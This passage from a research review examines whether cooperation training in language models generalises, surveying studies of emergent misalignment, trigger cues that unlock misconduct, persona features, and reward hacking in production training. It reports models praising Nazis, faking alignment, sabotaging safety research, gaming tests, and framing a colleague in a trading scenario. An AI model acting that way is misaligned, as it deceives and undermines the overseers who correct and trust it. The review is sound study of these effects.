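The observation step is the hardest to carry out. Researchers can tell a model that nobody will find out what it chose, but a capable model may correctly suspect that they will read its answer. One partial solution is to let chance also reduce the partner's payoff, so that the partner can't tell bad luck from a defection. Another is to use the last round of a game of known length, when retaliation is impossible. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses last rounds to separate models that value cooperation for its own sake from those that cooperate strategically. The Trust Game also rules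 out retaliation, because it ends when the second player decides, but the investor still learns what happened.

To vary the stakes, researchers could reuse the tests from *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), which put existing models in repeated dilemmas and varied the moral setting and whether the agent's survival was at risk. The models often failed to act morally when doing so went against their own interests. Running the same tests before and after cooperation training would show whether the training makes a model act morally more often in such cases.

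### An agent that infers what others value

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, took a different route to general cooperation. They designed a simulated agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, that cares about a partner to the extent that it believes the partner has the same values. It isn't a language model, and it makes each choice by maximizing this quantity:

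own payoff + (belief that the partner has the same values) × partner's payoff

The agent's belief starts at 0.5. If the agent can give up 1 so that its partner gets 3, giving is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 and keeping is worth 0, so the agent gives. More generally, it gives whenever its belief exceeds the amount it gives up divided by the amount its partner gets, which here is one-third.

The agent then learns from what its partner does. It starts with a 0.25 probability that the partner is selfish and a 0.25 probability that the partner is altruistic, valuing everyone's payoff equally. It also allows for accidental moves, with a probability of about 1 per cent in this example. If the partner makes the same kind of gift, Bayes' rule raises the agent's probability that the partner is neither selfish nor altruistic from 0.5 to 0.66. If the partner keeps everything, that probability falls to 0.02,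 and another gift would be worth about −0.93.

The agent also accounts for what its partner believes. If the agent has just refused to help, the partner's refusal lowers the agent's opinion of the partner less, because it might be fair retaliation.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in a stream of games that varied in their costs, benefits and number of options. The options had no labels and came in random order, so a habit of choosing a certain name or position would not have helped. The agent needed no retraining, because its rule works with any set of payoffs.

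They then simulated evolution in a population of reciprocators, selfish players and altruists, in which successful types became more common. Reciprocators did best when each pair played at least three games. When pairs met only once, reciprocators still did best if other players could usually see what happened, but selfish players won if others rarely could.

The researchers built in the agent's concern for similar partners, its initial trust, the list of possible types and the method of inference. It also knows every player's payoffs. During its life the agent learns only what kind of partner it faces, and evolution changes only how common each type is. The simulations show that an agent with these values can cooperate successfully across many games, but they don't show how reward could produce such values in a learner that lacks them.

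The agent follows the same rule whether or not it is watched. It would secretly help a complete stranger whenever the stranger would gain more than twice what the agent gave up, so it would pass a simple version of the observation step. But it stops valuing the payoffs of anyone it believes to have different values, including altruists who would help it unconditionally.

Beliefs about other people also affect how language models cooperate. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI assistants, without rewarding any copy for cooperating. Most users in the prosocial copies' documents wanted to help others, while most in the antisocial copies' documents wanted to exploit others.

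Kumar and colleagues then gave each copy $10 in a trust game and let it choose how much to send. The prosocial copies sent more to strangers. When the partner was a person whose record showed ten exchanges with very little returned, the prosocial copies sent $4.30 on average and the antisocial copies sent $0.08. But the antisocial copies sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return, so their distrust was specific to people. In a simulation of a shared resource, one antisocial agent among four others led all 15 groups to exhaust the resource, while 14 of 15 groups with one prosocial agent sustained it.

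These effects appeared in several games, although the documents were about the users of AI assistants. Much of the change seems to have been in trust, which isn't the same as concern for others. Concern should show most clearly in the Dictator Game, where the recipient can't give anything back. There, the prosocial copies gave more on average to a user of an AI assistant, but the antisocial copies varied considerably between training runs.

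## When narrow training changes a language model's conduct broadly

Cooperation that models learned in one game carried over only partly to other games. Training on some other narrow tasks, however, has changed how a model behaves in almost every setting. Most of this research concerns misconduct, such as writing insecure code, giving dangerous advice or cheating on tests, and hardly any of it measures cooperation. It is still relevant to cooperation because it examines whether training a model on one kind of act creates a habit limited to similar situations or changes the model's character.

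### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 new examples. Each example paired a request for Python code with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck.

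Training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many other ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to earlier work by some of the same researchers, reports that about 20 per cent of the answers from one model trained this way were misaligned. The model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts.

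Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became misaligned on the ordinary questions, so learning to write insecure code wasn't enough to cause the change. Betley and colleagues suggested that intent made the difference, since a well-meaning assistant might write insecure code for a teacher but wouldn't give it without warning to someone who trusted it.

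Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. (Edward Turner is not Alex Turner, the co-founder of shard theory.) *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the team found it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. It also distinguishes emergent misalignment from a jailbreak, because the misaligned models can still refuse directly harmful requests.

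### Broad misconduct behind a narrow cue

When Betley and colleagues reworded their questions to look like coding tasks, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20 to 65 per cent. In another experiment, Evil Numbers, misaligned answers appeared only when the questions resembled the training examples.

Researchers can also add the cue deliberately. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 6,000 insecure answers and 6,000 secure ones, adding an odd string of characters only to the requests that received insecure answers. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the string was present and acceptable ones when it was absent.

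Dubiński and colleagues showed that a cue can trigger misaligned answers even if nobody meant to plant it. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user was bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. They found the same pattern after training on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, and after training on insecure code first and then on chat.

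| Model and training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

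The last row updates the original control result. Models trained on code for teachers pass the ordinary test, but GPT-4.1 fails more often when a question includes a note about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o fails only 0.3 per cent of the time.

In these experiments, a narrow trigger brings out broad misconduct. A request to format an answer as a Python string can elicit extreme opinions and harmful advice on subjects unrelated to programming. A cooperative tendency could likewise depend on a narrow trigger but affect many kinds of behavior. The agent whose training rounds all contained the words "joint venture" might be generous, honest and patient in every kind of task that mentions a joint venture, and in no others. A test that varied the task but kept those words would make its cooperativeness look general.

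The toy model of log-odds suggests why mixing in ordinary chat can tie misconduct to a cue. The chat examples contain whatever general feature favours misconduct but not the coding cue, so training on them lowers the general weight and leaves the cue weight unchanged. If the good and bad examples look alike, no cue separates them, and mixing should protect the language model less.

Results from OpenAI fit this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) mixed secure and insecure answers to the same kind of coding request. Training GPT-4o on a set that was 75 per cent insecure made it mildly misaligned on ordinary questions. With health advice, 25 per cent bad answers were enough. The two groups used different questions and graders, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it gives developers reason to be careful when they mix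 cooperative tasks with tasks that reward working alone. If the two kinds look different, the model can easily learn to cooperate only on the cooperative tasks.

### Why training tends to find the broad solution

A model could fit the insecure-code examples by learning to write insecure code and changing nothing else. Soligo, Edward Turner, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated why this doesn't usually happen, and found that the narrow solution exists but training doesn't reach it by default. To reach it, they added a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Such a penalty can discourage a model from changing its answers outside the training subject.

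They concluded that the general solution is more efficient and more stable. A solution is efficient if it fits the training examples well for the size of the change it makes to the model, and stable if slightly altering that change barely worsens the fit.

Suppose training has to raise the log-odds of bad medical advice by 6. The model already has a strong feature for giving harmful answers of any kind, active at strength 3, and a weak feature for giving harmful answers only about medicine, active at strength 1. The broad feature is more efficient, since on its own it would need a weight of only 2, while the narrow one would need a weight of 6. If both weights start at zero, the broad feature's weight grows three times as fast and supplies nine-tenths of the increase. In the earlier example, the same rule favoured a prominent cue over the social dilemma and made the agent's cooperation narrow.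 Here it makes the misconduct broad because the more prominent feature happens to be the general one.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning schedule, which controls the size of training steps at each stage. They found no strong runs that fitted the examples at least as well while leaving the model better behaved in general.

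The effect of rewarding cooperation would again depend on what the model has already learned. If its strongest relevant feature is one for recognising game-theory puzzles, rewarding cooperation in a few games could teach it to cooperate only in such puzzles.

### OpenAI's persona features

Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o for the features that training on bad answers strengthens. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, in this case 2.1 million, few of which are active at once. They compared each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after the training, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then added these features to the original model's activity one at a time to see which made it misbehave, and narrowed the list to ten.

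The most powerful of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that give a model a role to play. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm.

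One explanation of emergent misalignment is that a model learns to imitate the characters in its pretraining text. Fine-tuning on insecure code makes the model more likely to write such code, and it can do this by strengthening a character who would write it. This also strengthens the character's other habits.

Training with rewards had the same effect as training on examples. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini with a grader that rewarded bad answers about code, health, law or car maintenance, and the model became misaligned. Each reward was a single number, which couldn't have taught the model much about how to be malicious, so they suspect that training drew on something already in it. A version of o3-mini without safety training sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

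In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such features to their likely origins. They searched a million web documents for the texts most closely connected with the features they had found in four open-weight models, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent.

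Wang and colleagues found, however, that models misbehaved in different ways depending on their training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a wish for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misconduct in any of the trained models.

Good conduct could also spread from a narrow task. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1 per cent. A similar amount of correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, brought the score down to 0.5 per cent. But although its broad misconduct had nearly gone by the end of the retraining, the model given health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

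This recovery is the closest any of these experiments comes to broad good conduct from narrow good training. But GPT-4o behaved well before anyone trained it on insecure code, so the extra training may have restored its old character rather than created a better one. The speed of the recovery may also be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery that depended largely on differences in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, the researchers could push their models into misalignment and back repeatedly.

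### Reward hacking in production training

Both insecure code and deliberately bad advice are artificial training sets. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that learned to reward hack in coding environments from the company's real training, earning reward by exploiting flaws in the tests. The model also began to pretend to be aligned, sabotage AI safety research and cooperate with malicious people.

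Anthropic then gave the model safety training, using human feedback on prompts that resembled ordinary chat. According to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task with tools. The 70 per cent is a share of the earlier misconduct, so a model that had misbehaved in 30 per cent of runs before safety training would still misbehave in up to 21 per cent afterwards.

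Shard theory easily explains this result, because the model's conduct improved in conversations, where it had been rewarded. If the same holds for cooperation, teaching a model to be considerate by rating its chats might do little to change how it treats another company's agent in a negotiation.

Later studies disagree about how often learning to cheat spreads to other conduct. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that it spread when they trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. By the end, the model exploited the tests nearly every time, and it was more misaligned on their measures than copies that had never learned to cheat.

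One of those measures comes unusually close to testing cooperation. The model acts as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand the AI program if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. It can then frame a colleague by fabricating a violation. Jose and Stastny averaged this test with nine other scores, so their overall result mostly reflects other kinds of misconduct.

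Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated Anthropic's study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and reproduced only some of its results. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned context-dependent ways to cheat, and sometimes found new ones in new environments, but showed no wider change of character. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found something in between: models trained to cheat on real coding problems were more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but were not misaligned on the standard questions.

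### Inoculation prompting

In the perfect-labels experiment, deleting an instruction from the training examples made a model cheat more, even though every answer in the examples was honest. Inoculation prompting uses instructions to reduce bad behaviour. Developers leave the bad training examples unchanged but add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then remove it after training.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learns to do both. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction had kept the model from learning to answer in Spanish by default, even though every training answer was in both Spanish and capitals.

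Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model less. The difference could be large, because under the update rule the push toward a trained response shrinks as that response becomes more likely. If the model would answer in Spanish 1 per cent of the time unprompted, the push toward Spanish is proportional to 0.99. If the instruction raises that to 99 per cent, the push is proportional to 0.01, while the push toward capitals stays the same.

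Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three training sets that cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code. In each case the model learned the narrow task but was much less misaligned on other questions. An instruction similar in form that didn't describe the insecure code did not reduce misalignment.

Anthropic's production study reported that telling the model that cheating was acceptable cut the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model kept cheating. Jose and Stastny got the same result, with misalignment about as low as in models that had never cheated. They note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

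Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can leave a trigger behind. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the inoculated copies rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when the instruction was absent, while models trained without inoculation did so 31 per cent of the time. But when the instruction was present, the inoculated copies claimed to be Hitler nearly every time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often produced the same claim. Results varied widely between copies, and another wording left fewer triggers.

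The method worked better under conditions closer to Anthropic's, in which a model learns from its own answers and reasons in writing before answering. After GPT-4.1 learned from its own false answers to trivia questions, repeating the training instruction brought out misalignment in 11.6 per cent of answers, compared with 21.6 per cent after it learned from another model's false answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 also learned from another model's false answers, and its misalignment rate was 3.1 per cent when the training included the reasoning as well as the answers.

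Jose and Stastny tried to get the benefit without controlling the later training. They first trained their model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct because it helps developers find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and kept doing so when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without the documents or an inoculating instruction. Its average scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. A model can apparently adopt a favorable opinion of an act without this changing what it learns from performing it.

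Most important for shard theory, rewarding the same act can have different wider effects. This may also be true of cooperation. If the instructions order a model to share, the order is enough to explain the sharing, and the reward may mostly strengthen obedience. If the model shares unprompted, the reward is more likely to strengthen whatever else would lead a model to share.

### Shards or characters

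These results could mean that the model has many tendencies with different triggers, as shard theory holds, or that training selects among characters the model learned from human writing. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah set out the second view, which they don't claim is new, in Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026). They hold that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves.

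On the character account, rewarding a model for sharing in a trading game makes it more like characters who share, and in human writing such characters also tend to be honest and patient. The reward could therefore make the model more honest and patient too, even though only sharing was rewarded. The simplest form of shard theory predicts that the effect will be strongest in situations that resemble the trading game and weaker in those that resemble it less.

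Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured that distance in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before training a model, they compared its internal activity on each of 822 questions with its average activity on the bad training examples. After training, they had GPT-5.4 grade how evil the model's answers were. The closer a question had been to the training examples, the more evil the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfectly consistent decline.

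Li and colleagues found no such consistent decline in models they instructed to be evil, which suggests that bad training does something other than switch on an evil character for all purposes. They also rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content, and this cut misalignment on the usual questions by 52.5 per cent on average. The direction in a model's internal activity that went with misconduct was similar after training on bad medical and bad financial advice, but the directions after bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated.

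The last finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's toxic persona feature, which was active both after training on insecure code and after training on bad advice. The two groups studied different models and extracted their directions differently, so both results may be right. Li and colleagues' grader agreed only moderately with human ratings, and they tested training on examples but not training by reward.

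The table compares what each account most naturally predicts.

| Question | Many shards | Selection among characters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does misconduct fade as questions get less like training? | Yes | Only if the character appears less often | It fades (Li and colleagues) |
| Can an instruction with the opposite meaning act as a trigger? | Yes, if it shares words with the original | No | It often can (Dubiński and colleagues) |
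| Do traits that text links to an act come along when the act is rewarded? | Only if they were active when the reward came | Yes | They do for a new link, but documents didn't undo an old one (Jose and Stastny) |
| Does good training on one subject repair conduct on others? | Mostly on similar subjects | Yes | Largely, though the original habit recovers less (Wang and colleagues) |

The evidence for the third row comes from a further experiment, in which Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge acts by their consequences. A model trained on these documents and then rewarded for hacking appealed to consequences much more often in its moral judgements. Neither the documents nor the hacking had this effect alone. Nobody rewarded the model for its ethical views, so the association between hacking and this moral reasoning must have come from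 the documents. Shard theory can accommodate this result, because pretraining shapes the concepts that shards use, but the character account predicts it more directly.

Both accounts are too loose for the evidence to refute either outright. A supporter of the character account can say that a model has several characters and that the cue selects one. Dubiński and colleagues themselves use the term "conditional personas". A shard theorist can call a character an unusually broad shard. The accounts differ in which traits they predict will appear together. The character account predicts traits that go together in human writing, while shard theory predicts traits that happened to be rewarded together.

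The character account may also become less accurate as training by reward expands. Anthropic is unsure whether later training gives a model goals that don't belong to any character, and notes that companies increased such training substantially during 2025. A commenter on *The persona selection model* contrasted it with a forecast that heavy reinforcement learning will distort the existing character rather than replace it. If that forecast is right, a model could keep a pleasant manner while years of rewarded task completion wore away its concern for partners.

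A third account doesn't require choosing between shards and characters. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) starts from the principle that training favours patterns of thought when the behaviour they cause gets those patterns selected. In a cooperative game, training could favour concern for a partner or a wish for a high score, and the principle alone isn't enough to predict which will win.

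*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the account also leaves out reflection. A commenter on the original post wondered how the model applies to a system that keeps learning after release, since selection would then never stop. If its partners could reward or punish it during use, such a system might keep gaining new reasons to cooperate or losing old ones.

These broad effects are also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured rates shift substantially when researchers grade the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and it describes the cause of the effects as still contested. The paper introduces a test of eight kinds of misconduct that pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, so that a general loss of ability isn't mistaken for malice.

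A similar design could settle more about cooperation than any of these studies has. Researchers would reward a model for cooperating in games that contain a cue, and for ordinary work in tasks that don't. A matched copy would receive the same rewards for moves that help nobody. They would then test both copies, with and without the cue, on sharing with strangers and on conduct that the games never involved, such as admitting a mistake. The model would have learned something like a character triggered by the cue if the cue produced honesty as well as sharing, but only a habit if it produced just the cooperative move.
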